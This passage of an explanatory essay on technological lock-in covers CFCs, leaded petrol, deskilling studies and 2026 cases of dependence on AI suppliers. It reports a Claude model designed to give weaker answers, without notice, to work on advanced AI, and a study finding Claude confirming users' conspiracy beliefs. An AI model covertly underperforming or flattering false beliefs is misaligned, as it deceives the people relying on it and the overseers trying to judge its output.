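Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed the story in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They found that the Navy's comparison of the two keyboards was badly designed, and that Dvorak, who had a financial interest in his keyboard, was the Navy's expert on such studies during the war. In a 1956 test for the US government, Earle Strong retrained ten typists on the Dvorak keyboard. They needed more than 25 days, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed. After that, QWERTY typists given extra training improved more than they did. Dvorak's supporters accuse Strong of bias too. Later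 ergonomic studies generally put Dvorak's advantage at a few per cent.

David's own figure also weakens his argument. If retraining paid for itself in ten days, any large employer could have retrained its typists and made money without waiting for anyone else to change. A typist might take the new skill to another firm, but few would leave within ten days. Most computers now let users change the keyboard layout in a settings menu, so they only have to learn the new one, yet very few do, probably because the gain is small. Arthur's model still explains how lock-in could happen, but QWERTY is weak evidence that lock-in has done serious harm.

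### Technologies that people gave up

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) came close to meeting all four conditions. Chemists developed them around 1930 to replace refrigerator coolants that were often poisonous or flammable. CFCs were neither, and manufacturers soon put them into air conditioners, spray cans and foam. In 1974 Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which shields life from ultraviolet light. The harm would be slow and global. The United States and a few other countries banned most CFC spray cans within several years, but other uses kept growing despite the warning.

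In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Two years later, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut production of chemicals that destroy ozone, and they later strengthened the treaty to end production almost completely. The treaty also encouraged countries to join by restricting trade with those that stayed outside, and a fund created in 1990 helped poorer countries pay for the change. In a 2022 assessment for the United Nations, scientists projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world and around 2066 over Antarctica.

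Leaded petrol took much longer to abandon. General Motors researchers discovered in 1921 that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking. Several workers who made the compound died of lead poisoning in 1924, and public health experts warned the following year that exhaust fumes might poison the public. Oil companies sold leaded petrol for another half-century. By then engines and refineries relied on lead, which made it harder to give up.

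The United States began to reduce the lead in petrol in the 1970s, partly because lead ruined the catalytic converters carmakers were fitting to clean up exhaust. National health surveys found that the average lead level in Americans' blood fell by 37 per cent between 1976 and 1980, closely following the fall in leaded petrol. This made the harm, and the benefit of stopping, very hard to dispute. Algeria became the last country to stop selling leaded petrol for cars, in 2021. Leaded petrol arguably met all four conditions for decades and was still phased out, which shows that a trap need not be permanent, although this one did damage for about a century.

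Three things made it easier to withdraw from both technologies:

- **Substitutes.** People could keep their refrigerators and cars, because industry could supply other coolants and other ways to prevent knocking. Some substitutes caused new trouble. Hydrofluorocarbons, which replaced many CFCs, are powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments agreed to reduce those as well.
- **Few producers.** A handful of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs and lead additives. DuPont alone made about a quarter of all CFCs. Governments could regulate these companies without having to persuade every owner of a car or a refrigerator.
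- **Measurable harm.** Scientists could measure ozone in the sky and lead in blood. They could also catch cheats. In 2018 researchers reported that emissions of one banned CFC had risen again, and others traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell.

These conditions are weaker for fossil fuels. The harm is measurable, but many companies and governments produce them, and for a long time the substitutes cost more. Measurement was not enough for the Skolts. According to Itkonen, Pelto analysed reindeer ownership in 1958 and again in 1971, but by 1971 rising costs had already forced many herders out.

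AI is a mixed case. A small number of companies build the most capable models, which helps regulators, but open models that anyone can download weaken this advantage. The main substitute for an AI system is often a trained person, and training people takes much longer than refitting a factory. Some of the feared harms, such as the slow loss of skill or influence, also can't be measured with anything like a blood test.

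### Counting traps across the planet

Single cases cannot show how common traps are. The closest thing to a count is the study of "Anthropocene traps" by Søgaard Jørgensen and colleagues, which placed reliance on automation in an early or middle phase. First, 28 staff members at the Stockholm Resilience Centre named 61 processes that shape how humans affect the Earth in a survey. After a series of seminars, ten of the researchers proposed possible traps, and two half-day workshops reduced the proposals to 14.

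Five of the 14 traps are global, such as the spread of disease through a connected world. Another five are technology traps: fossil fuel infrastructure, chemical pollution, nuclear weapons, technological autonomy and false information. The remaining four concern damage that people don't notice because it happens slowly or far away. The researchers judged that 45 per cent of the possible effects of one trap on another make the second trap worse, while only 3 per cent weaken it. Technological autonomy is one of four traps that each worsen eight others, the most of any trap. The researchers also judged that it was growing, because investment in AI and robotics was rising, but acknowledged that many effects of AI were still largely unknown.

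The number 14 depends heavily on who took part. Nearly all the participants worked on or with sustainability research, and a group of historians or engineers might have produced a different list. The participants were also looking for traps. They did not sample technologies and count how many had become traps, so their result cannot be used to estimate how often adoption goes wrong.

The withdrawals from CFCs and leaded petrol also weaken the study's claim that technologies trap people because inventions rarely vanish. The study makes this claim about four of its five technology traps. Chemists still know how to make CFCs and lead additives, but the world has almost entirely stopped using them for their old purposes. South Africa built six nuclear weapons and then dismantled them. These technologies stayed in use because of the rewards for using them, and governments were able to change those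 rewards.

### The danger of blocking machines

In *The Technology Trap* (2019), the economist Carl Frey argues the reverse, that societies were trapped in poverty when they kept labour-saving machines out. Before the industrial revolution, rulers opposed such machines because they feared that unemployed workers would riot, and craft guilds opposed them to protect their members' incomes. According to a well-known story, Elizabeth I refused William Lee a patent for his knitting machine in 1589 because she feared it would make her subjects beggars.

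Blocking machines can also meet the conditions of a trap. It appealed to the ruler and the guild each time, but it mostly harmed later generations, who stayed poorer than they might have been. In Frey's account, Britain escaped because its government switched from opposing machines to supporting them. Merchants and manufacturers had gained political influence, and a country that rejected machines risked falling behind its foreign rivals. When textile workers known as Luddites smashed machinery between 1811 and 1816, the government sent some 12,000 troops against them.

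The workers had good reason to object. In *Engels' Pause* (2009), the economic historian Robert Allen estimated how Britain's growth reached its workers:

| Period | Rise in output per worker | Rise in real wages |
|---|---|---|
| 1780–1840 | 46% | 12% |
| 1840–1900 | 90% | 123% |

If real wages, meaning wages adjusted for changes in prices, had kept pace with output, they would have been about 30 per cent higher in 1840 than they were. Handloom weavers, who competed directly with the power loom, fared much worse than average. Their earnings fell by more than half in the early nineteenth century. Wages eventually caught up, but a weaver who was 30 in 1810 was unlikely to live long enough to benefit.

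Economic historians still argue about these figures. Gregory Clark's wage estimates show larger gains before 1840. Allen blames the machines only in part. In his model, industry needed a great deal of new capital, so profits took a larger share of income until enough capital had accumulated, and then wages rose.

Frey's broader claim is harder to prove than the gap in wages, because a country can lack machines for other reasons. Allen argues that industry began in Britain because wages there were high and coal was cheap, so a machine that saved labour by burning coal paid for itself. In France or India, where labour cost less, the same machine could lose money even if nobody tried to block it.

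Delay can still do great harm, even when no workers object. Rogers describes how the English captain James Lancaster tested lemon juice against scurvy on a voyage to India in 1601. The men on the one ship given the juice stayed healthy, but 110 of the 278 sailors on his three other ships had died by the halfway point. The British Navy did not adopt citrus juice for all its ships until 1795, partly because other remedies had their own supporters. Waiting until every consequence was clear would have prevented the harm from leaded petrol, but more sailors would have died of scurvy.

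For the Skolts and the weavers, the main problem was who bore the losses. Each machine made some people richer, and they could have compensated those who lost out, but nothing obliged them to. Frey's explanation of resistance depends on this, because workers who expect to share in the gains from a machine have much less reason to fight it.

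## How hard is it to stop using AI once an organisation relies on it?

Refrigerator makers could give up CFCs because other coolants did the same job. An organisation that wants to give up an AI system can replace it with another AI system or with people. In 2026, users faced this choice after a government order, a company takeover and a dispute over military contracts. In all three cases, they mostly looked for another AI system.

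### Why using AI might call for more AI

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that dependence on AI could reinforce itself. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research charity. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran Scale AI at the time, a company that prepares training data for AI developers. The paper is mainly about national security and covers this argument in half a page, without data, so each step needs to be checked separately.

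| Step in the argument | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Firms that refuse AI fall behind those that use it | Predicted for most industries |
| AI sets a pace of work that only more AI can match | Observed in a few tasks, such as hiring |
| Firms hand over bigger jobs, from emails to whole departments and supply chains | Observed for emails and software, predicted for departments and supply chains |
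| People lose the skills to take the work back, and vital services cannot run without AI | Predicted |
| Armed forces cannot remove AI without exposing their country to attack | Predicted |

The second step makes the dependence self-reinforcing, as in hiring. In June 2025 the New York Times reported that applications on LinkedIn had risen by more than 45 per cent in a year, to about 11,000 a minute, as job-seekers used AI to write them. If a vacancy that once drew 60 applications now draws 600, a recruiter who can read 60 a day needs two working weeks to read them all. The recruiter can ignore most of them or use AI to sort them, which gives applicants a reason to use AI to get past the sorting.

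This works only where people gain from speed or volume. A care home, for example, does not attract residents by talking to them faster. Rules can also slow the pace for everyone. After the "flash crash" of May 2010, when American share prices plunged and mostly recovered within minutes, regulators made exchanges pause trading in any share whose price moves too sharply. Computers still do much of the trading, but the pause gives people time to look at what is happening.

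Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI to a power grid, which nobody can shut off without immense damage. The comparison, like Butler's letter about machines, assumes that people would have to switch everything off at once. They also advise governments to bring AI into their weapons and command systems, because rivals will, but to do so carefully. They foresee the harm and still recommend adoption, as people do in a trap that foresight alone cannot prevent.

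### Three sources of exit cost

Part of the difficulty comes from the organisation's ties to its AI supplier. It may have signed a long contract, stored its data in the supplier's format or connected the model to dozens of other programs. Instructions written for one model can also work badly with another, so an organisation that switches models has to test them all again.

Stopping can also be hard because the staff who did the work before, and the procedures they followed, may be gone. In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia said it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI system to answer calls. The staff's union said that calls were increasing. In August the bank admitted that it had misjudged the need for the jobs and let the staff keep them. It could reverse the decision within weeks because most of the staff had not yet left.

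The last source is the environment, meaning rivals and customers who now take AI speed for granted. Take the firm in the first section, which earns 2 a year less with AI than with its old human process. Suppose its customers are used to same-day answers and would pay a slower firm 3 a year less. Going back would then leave the firm 1 a year worse off than keeping AI, even if all its old staff were still available. Better preparation cannot remove this cost, because it recurs every year. It would disappear only if the firm's rivals also slowed down, because customers could then no longer get same-day answers anywhere.

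### A model that disappeared in five hours

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. According to *Grounded*, an AI Central newsletter article, the US Commerce Department ordered the company three days later to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably tell foreign users from Americans, so it switched the model off for everyone. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by 9:59 p.m. any program that called Fable 5 received an error message pointing to Opus 4.8, an older Claude model.

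When Fable 5 was suspended, most users could switch quickly. New conversations moved automatically to another Claude model, though conversations already under way in Fable 5 broke off (am.ee, *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida*, 2026). Britain's AI minister said that the suspension had also affected British customers and that it raised the issue of technological sovereignty. The model returned almost three weeks later. After about a week, Anthropic removed it from ordinary subscriptions and charged for each use (Mehta, *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today*, 2026).

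This is weak evidence that AI is easy to give up. Customers had used Fable 5 for only three days, so no firm had dismissed its staff because of it, and a slightly weaker model was ready to take over. The speed of the withdrawal matters more, because a firm that had relied on Fable 5 for a year would also have had less than five hours to react.

A supplier can also withdraw part of a service without telling customers. AI Central reports that Anthropic originally designed Fable 5 to give weaker answers, without notice, to requests the model classified as work on building advanced AI models. Developers found this in the documentation within hours, and Anthropic apologised and promised to make such changes visible. Until then, affected customers had no way of knowing that they needed a replacement.

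### A cut-off that never happened

Software developers use Cursor to write code with AI models from several suppliers. SpaceX, which also owns the AI developer xAI, bought Cursor in August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI said in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms, and proposed to cut Cursor off on 12 November. That gave users 76 days, the longest notice the contract allowed.

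Cursor's chief executive said that only about 5 per cent of Cursor's traffic went to OpenAI's models. International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models* adds that users could still have reached those models through their own OpenAI accounts or through Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud services. Those routes would not have replaced everything, because several of Cursor's most convenient features work only with access that Cursor itself supplies, as Popular AI (2026) reports in *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off*.

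OpenAI extended access on the day of the deadline, as Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) reports. On 2 December it dropped the plan under a new agreement with SpaceX, according to *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). Nobody had to switch, so the case gives no figure for what switching would have cost, but it does show how much protection a contract can give. In June 2025, by contrast, the head of Windsurf, a similar coding program, complained that Anthropic had cut most of the program's direct access to Claude with less than five days' notice.

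### Seven months to leave Claude

The Pentagon's break with Anthropic is a better test, because military staff had built Claude into important work. Until early 2026, Claude was the only AI system that could run in the department's classified cloud, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, while the department insisted on using it for any lawful purpose. On 27 February, the day before the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered Claude phased out within six months.

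Experts disagreed about how long the Pentagon would take to replace Claude, Anthropic's AI model, because they were estimating different parts of the work. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* estimated that the technical swap would take minutes but that people would need much longer to retrain. The head of a defence contractor told Reuters, in a story Military Times ran as *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), that getting a replacement certified for military networks could take 12 to 18 months. The same story reports that Pentagon staff had gone back to searching some large datasets by hand in Excel. Palantir, a software company, had used Anthropic's coding tool to build parts of Maven, the military's intelligence and targeting platform, and would have to rebuild them. Some staff deliberately delayed the switch because they were still using Claude.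 The technology chief of one federal agency also delayed because he expected the government and Anthropic to settle, which would have made switching pointless.

Small companies moved faster. Within a week of the order, Capital Brief quoted an investor who said that defence start-ups he backed were already replacing Claude.

On 10 September the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said that about 90 per cent of the work had moved off Anthropic and that Maven had switched "months ago". He also said that users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The department announced on 5 October that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, more than five weeks after its own deadline. But former officials and contractors told the BBC that staff had still been using Claude the week before,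 including in operations against Iran, and that it was part of Maven (MyJoyOnline, *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*). Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, later said that the replacement had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*).

Outsiders cannot check either version. Michael and Sankar had an incentive to call the change easy, and some of the people who called it hard preferred Claude. Nobody has published the total cost. Even by Michael's account, the department needed more than six months to move nine-tenths of the work, despite a direct order and several rival suppliers. That is far longer than a technical swap would take, and about half the time the contractor estimated for certification.

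Conflicting court rulings made planning harder for other firms. A California judge ruled for Anthropic in August, but in September a Washington appeals court upheld the Pentagon's decision, as MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* explains. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warns government contractors who rely on Claude that they could break their contracts and suffer disruption. In mid-November, Anthropic was still asking the appeals court to rehear the case.

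### When everyone fails together

Michael said relying on one model had been a mistake, whether or not the Pentagon had a dispute with its maker. The risk to society is greater when many organisations rely on the same model, because they then fail together, which engineers call correlated failure.

If 100 hospitals each lose their AI system on 1 per cent of days, an average of one hospital is without it each day. If the failures are independent, the chance that ten or more hospitals fail on the same day is less than one in ten million, so a hospital that loses its system can nearly always send patients to another. If all 100 use one supplier, the average is still one hospital a day, but all of them lose their systems together on three or four days a year, and none can send patients to another.

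A second supplier helps only if it fails at different times from the first. If two systems are each down 1 per cent of the time and fail independently, both will be down at once for about 53 minutes a year. If a tenth of each system's downtime comes from shared causes, that rises to about nine and a half hours.

Organisations can easily overlook a cause that would cut off both their main AI model and its backup. On 18 November 2025 a faulty file crashed software at Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic for a large share of the world's websites. For several hours, many people could not reach ChatGPT or Claude, although neither model was faulty. A firm that used one as a backup for the other could have lost access to both.

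Different models can also make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice tests, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. If each question has four options, they would match by chance 33 per cent of the time. More accurate models had especially similar errors, even when they came from different developers. A bank that uses one model to check another's loan decisions may therefore catch fewer mistakes than it expects.

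### Do exit plans and switching rights work?

European law already tries to limit dependence on technology suppliers. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms in the European Union since January 2025. They must make and test an exit plan for each outside technology service that supports a critical function. The plan must let them stop using the service without disrupting their business or harming their customers. An AI model that helps a bank approve loans could easily fall under this rule.

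There is little public evidence on how well these plans work when a supplier withdraws. Supervisors have tested whether firms can list their technology suppliers properly, which is a more basic task. In a 2024 trial, before the law applied, about 1,000 firms submitted their lists and only 6.5 per cent passed every quality check. The result is less alarming than it looks, because many of the rest had only a few faults, but a firm cannot plan to leave a supplier that is missing from its list.

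DORA also requires firms to write a transition period into their contracts for critical services. This would help a firm whose supplier wants to end a contract, as OpenAI did with Cursor, but it would not have helped much with Fable 5, because Anthropic was obeying a government order.

The EU Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives customers of cloud services a right to switch suppliers. It probably covers many AI services that run in the cloud. A supplier cannot demand more than two months' notice and must normally complete the move within 30 days, or within seven months if it shows that 30 days is technically unfeasible. From January 2027, suppliers cannot charge for the switch.

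Such rules address a real problem. Britain's competition authority found in 2025 that fewer than 1 per cent of cloud customers changed supplier in a year, though some of those who stayed may have been satisfied. But the right to switch helps customers who want to leave, not those whose supplier has dropped them. It also covers the customer's own data but not the supplier's trade secrets. A firm that has paid to adapt a supplier's model to its work can therefore take its training examples with it, but probably not the adapted model.

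### Going back to paper

A manual fallback protects an organisation even if every AI supplier fails. The best evidence on how well it works comes from hospitals that lost their ordinary computers. American hospitals must have contingency plans for this, and they need them when criminals lock their systems and demand a ransom. *Hacked to Pieces?* (2023), by Claire McGlave, Hannah Neprash and Sayeh Nikpay, found that hospitals treated about a fifth fewer patients in the first week of an attack, and that patients already in hospital when it began became more likely to die. It estimated that the attacks killed between 42 and 67 patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, from 2016 to 2021.

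The paper fallback kept hospitals open, but with less capacity and more deaths. Losing an AI model should usually do less damage, because patient records and laboratory results would still be available. But hospital staff in those years used paper often enough to know how it worked, whereas an office that has handed a task to AI agents may have nobody who has ever done it by hand.

### Models that nobody can switch off

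Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that anyone can run a copy on their own computers. Nobody can switch off such a copy remotely, so it protects the user against a supplier that changes its mind and against an order like the one that stopped Fable 5. The user still has to pay for the computers and for people who can run them.

It can also be hard to find a suitable replacement model. Under30CEO's *Chinese AI Models Face a Rethink as Cursor Weighs an Exit* (2026) describes a report in which two US House committees found that no American open-weight model matched the mix of price and quality that buyers want. Cursor had built one of its models on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It told the committees that it would look into moving away from Chinese models because of geopolitical risk.

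Governments can also forbid the use of a model they cannot switch off. In October 2026, US agencies ordered products from the Chinese developer DeepSeek removed from federal procurement. Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026) notes that the order for civilian agencies names the company's free open models as a threat. A company that sells nothing to the US government could keep using its copy, but a federal contractor might lose both its main supplier and its backup to this kind of order.

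### Changing supplier is not the same as giving up AI

Most of these measures help an organisation to change its AI supplier. A bank can satisfy DORA with a plan to move from one AI company to another, and the Pentagon left Claude mainly by adopting ChatGPT and other models. Parts of the Pentagon may have become more dependent on AI even as it became less dependent on Anthropic. During the switch, one official told Vincent that he refused to look at any work his team had not put through AI at least once.

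If switching between AI suppliers is easy, managers may be more willing to dismiss the people who used to do the work, because knowing that another supplier is available makes this less risky.

A single firm may depend on AI without being trapped by it. If several suppliers compete, none can easily overcharge the firm or threaten to withdraw its service, so the firm isn't trapped unless AI itself makes it worse off. For humanity as a whole, however, switching from one AI to another doesn't help if the danger comes from letting AI make most decisions, because an AI would still be making them.

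Firms that regret replacing people with AI sometimes hire people again. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. In 2025 its chief executive said that cost-cutting had gone too far and quality had suffered, and the company began recruiting people again. But it kept the assistant, so this was only a partial reversal. Many people can also learn customer service quickly, whereas replacing experienced engineers or analysts would take longer.

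An organisation could find out whether it can do without AI by regularly working without it. Suppose AI has doubled an office's output, and the staff work without it on one day in every 20. They lose half a day's output each time, or 2.5 per cent of the total. If AI has multiplied output by ten, the loss rises to just 4.5 per cent, but on days without AI the staff can serve only a tenth of the customers. Managers could use these drills to track how much of the work their staff can still do without AI. But a rival that skips the drills avoids the lost output, so few firms are likely to run them unless a regulator requires every firm to.

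## Do people who rely on AI lose the skills to work without it?

A firm can do a day's work without AI only if its staff still know how. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained how automation can erode the skills people need when it fails. She argued that engineers automate the tasks they understand well and leave the rest to the operator, who must also watch the machine and take over when it fails. People are poor at watching because their attention fades after about half an hour in which little happens. They also become worse at taking over because the machine now does the routine work that used to keep them in practice. Since machines tend to fail in unusual conditions, operators whose skills have declined must handle problems that require more skill than before.

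Bainbridge warned that this loss of skill could stay hidden for years. The first operators of an automated plant had run it by hand and could fall back on that experience, but their successors would have none. She concluded that operators of the most reliable machines may need the most training, since they almost never get to practise.

The crash of Air France flight 447 in June 2009 followed this pattern. Over the Atlantic, ice blocked the airliner's speed sensors and the autopilot switched off. The two co-pilots at the controls had no training in flying by hand at high altitude without reliable speed readings. The aircraft stalled and hit the sea less than five minutes after the autopilot switched off, killing all 228 people on board.

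Deskilling means losing a skill, or failing to acquire it, because a machine does the work. An experienced doctor who gets rusty may recover the skill with practice, but a trainee who never learned it would have to start from scratch. Many studies of AI measure only how hard people try while AI is helping them, not whether they lose skills or fail to acquire them.

### Doctors who already had the skill

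The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied how doctors performed without AI after four Polish centres had introduced such a system, in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025).

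A later review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, reports that the 19 doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 colonoscopies in the three months before AI arrived. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4 per cent of the 648 colonoscopies they did without AI. The fall of 6 percentage points has a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

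But the study did not randomly assign patients to the two periods, so the groups may have differed. After AI was introduced, even the colonoscopies that used it had a lower detection rate than before, about 25 per cent. Unless exposure to AI made doctors worse even when they were using it, something besides lost skill probably explains part of the fall.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that found no loss of skill after doctors stopped using AI. The trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of colonoscopies before AI was introduced and 27.2 per cent after it was withdrawn. The seven less experienced doctors improved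 from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with AI, then fell to 36.3 per cent without it. After adjustment for the patients' age, sex and symptoms, that final rate was not clearly different from their starting rate.

These results rule out a very large loss but not a moderate one. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval runs from about 23 per cent, which would be a fall, to about 31 per cent, which would be a rise. Three of the less experienced doctors also did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

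The timing of the tests may explain the disagreement. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, but the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may fade once doctors stop using AI. If so, a hospital that gave up AI would miss more adenomas for a time, but its experienced doctors would recover their skills. The Norwegians may also have had less to lose, because AI had not improved the experienced doctors' results.

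### Learners who never acquire it

The evidence is stronger for people who are still learning, partly because researchers can randomly assign them to work with or without AI. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a trial from a research programme at Anthropic. Fifty-two programmers had up to 35 minutes for two tasks using Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them had used before. Half could ask an assistant based on OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o, which could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

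The AI group scored about 4 points lower out of 27, which the researchers reported as a 17 per cent gap. If scores follow a bell curve, roughly three-quarters of the people without AI scored higher than the average person with it. The AI group was not significantly faster, because some members spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, the skill a person needs to check AI-written code. The programmers without AI ran into more errors during the tasks, typically three compared with one for those with AI, and had to fix them alone. Shen and Tamkin think they learned by running into these errors and fixing them.

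Screen recordings showed that the AI group had used the assistant in six ways:

| How the programmers used AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had AI write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Kept asking AI to find or fix errors | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
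| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had AI write code, then asked how it worked | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

This table is limited evidence because the groups are tiny and people chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may have been more eager to learn. The trial lasted about an hour, and none of the programmers needed Trio for their jobs. Anthropic describes them as mostly junior, although more than half had been coding for at least seven years. The researchers expect agents to do more harm than their chat assistant, since an agent requires even less thought from the user, but they did not test one.

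In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues report a much larger trial they ran with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school. During maths practice, some pupils used a version of GPT-4 that worked like ordinary ChatGPT. Others used a tutoring version, which had hints from teachers and instructions not to give away the answer. A third group had only their books and notes. Compared with that group, pupils with the ordinary version solved 48 per cent more practice problems, and those with the tutoring version solved 127 per cent more. In the exam that followed, without AI, pupils who had used the ordinary version scored 17 per cent lower than the books-and-notes group, but did not realise that they had learned less.

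In the trial, held in autumn 2023, GPT-4 got only about half of the practice problems right. Today's models make far fewer mistakes in school maths, so pupils would learn fewer wrong methods from them. But pupils would also have less reason to check the answers, and checking is one way to learn. Nobody can tell from this trial which effect would be larger.

Pupils with the tutoring version gave 127 per cent more correct answers during practice, but did about as well in the exam as pupils without AI. The better design therefore removed the harm but did not improve exam results. There is some evidence that training with AI can improve skills. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had trained with AI later did better colonoscopies than those who had trained without it. However, the study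 was retrospective and compared only six doctors.

Two recent studies suggest that how people use AI matters more than whether they have it. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), volunteers solved logic puzzles alone, then with AI help on request, then alone again. People asked for more help when the penalty for asking was smaller, and those who asked for it did worse once it was gone. Weaker solvers may have asked more often, so the help may not have caused the whole difference.

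*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) covers 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for competitive programming, from 2018 to 2025. Among ordinary users, those whose practice records looked more like AI-assisted work improved more slowly. This was not true of users who had reached elite contests that forbid AI. The researchers think qualifying rounds filter out people who let AI do their practice for them. An employer who judges programmers only by what they produce with AI does not filter out such people.

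### Less effort is not less skill

Many alarming reports about AI and the mind concern effort. In a 2025 survey by Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues, 319 people who use AI at work said that it often reduced the effort they put into critical thinking. Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues recorded the brain activity of 54 people writing essays and found weaker connections between brain regions in those who used ChatGPT. The ChatGPT users had an easier task, just as a cyclist on an electric bicycle has an easier ride and a lower pulse. Less effort may lead to less skill, as it seems to have done for the Turkish pupils, but researchers can establish that only by testing people after taking the AI away.

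Few studies have measured AI's effect on skills on a large scale. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that records of real AI use contain millions of observations but rarely show whether people learned anything, while most experiments that do measure learning have at most about a thousand participants. For most office work, there is no good evidence on how relying on AI for several years affects people's skills.

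### Skills that nobody misses

People have lost many skills to machines without regret. Calculators, which teachers once feared would ruin arithmetic, did little harm to children who had already learned to do the arithmetic themselves. In 1986 Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart combined 79 studies and found that pupils who used calculators alongside ordinary lessons generally kept or improved their pencil-and-paper skills. The exception was the fourth grade, at about age nine, where heavy use seemed to hold average pupils back.

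It can be hard to know which skills are safe to lose. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching navigation by the stars in 2006, when satellites had made it seem obsolete, and brought it back in 2015 because an enemy might jam the satellite signals.

AI might also become so reliable that people almost never need to take over. Suppose a worker handles 20 cases a day. If AI fails in one case in 100, the worker must step in about once a week and stays in practice. If it fails in one case in 100,000, the worker steps in about once in 20 years and will probably do it badly. The firm is still better off even if an unpractised worker does ten times as much damage in each failure, because failures are 1,000 times rarer and the total damage falls by 99 per cent.

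This answers Bainbridge well when failures are small and come one at a time. It is a weaker answer when a single failure can be catastrophic, as on flight 447, or when many systems fail together. Even a model that never makes a mistake can become unavailable, as Claude Fable 5 did for almost three weeks. People may also need skill outside emergencies, because someone who cannot do a job will find it hard to tell whether AI is doing what they want.

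### Handing over judgement

In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues, some of them at Anthropic, accept that losing a skill is often harmless, and give navigating by the stars as an example. They are concerned with situational disempowerment, which they define as the extent to which a person has false beliefs about reality, makes value judgements that are not truly their own, or acts against their own values. Losing a skill counts as disempowerment only if the person needed it to avoid one of these.

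The researchers had AI models examine 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could disempower someone, rather than confirmed cases, because a transcript seldom shows what a person values. The most common severe problem was distortion of reality, such as Claude confirming a user's belief in a conspiracy against them. Severe distortion appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe cases in which users handed moral judgements or personal decisions to Claude were rarer.

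About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential to disempower the user, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software. Some users sent messages that Claude had written for them and later regretted it. Yet people rated these conversations higher than average, so training models to please users could make the problem worse.

Sharma and colleagues calculate that at 100 million conversations a day, a rate of 0.076 per cent would mean 76,000 severe cases daily. But a rate this low is very sensitive to mistakes. If the AI wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 1,000 as severe, these errors alone would exceed the reported rate. When the researchers compared its ratings with people's, more than 95 per cent were within one step on a four-step scale, which is not precise enough to rule out such errors. The AI probably also missed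 some severe cases, because people who act on bad advice may never return to say so.

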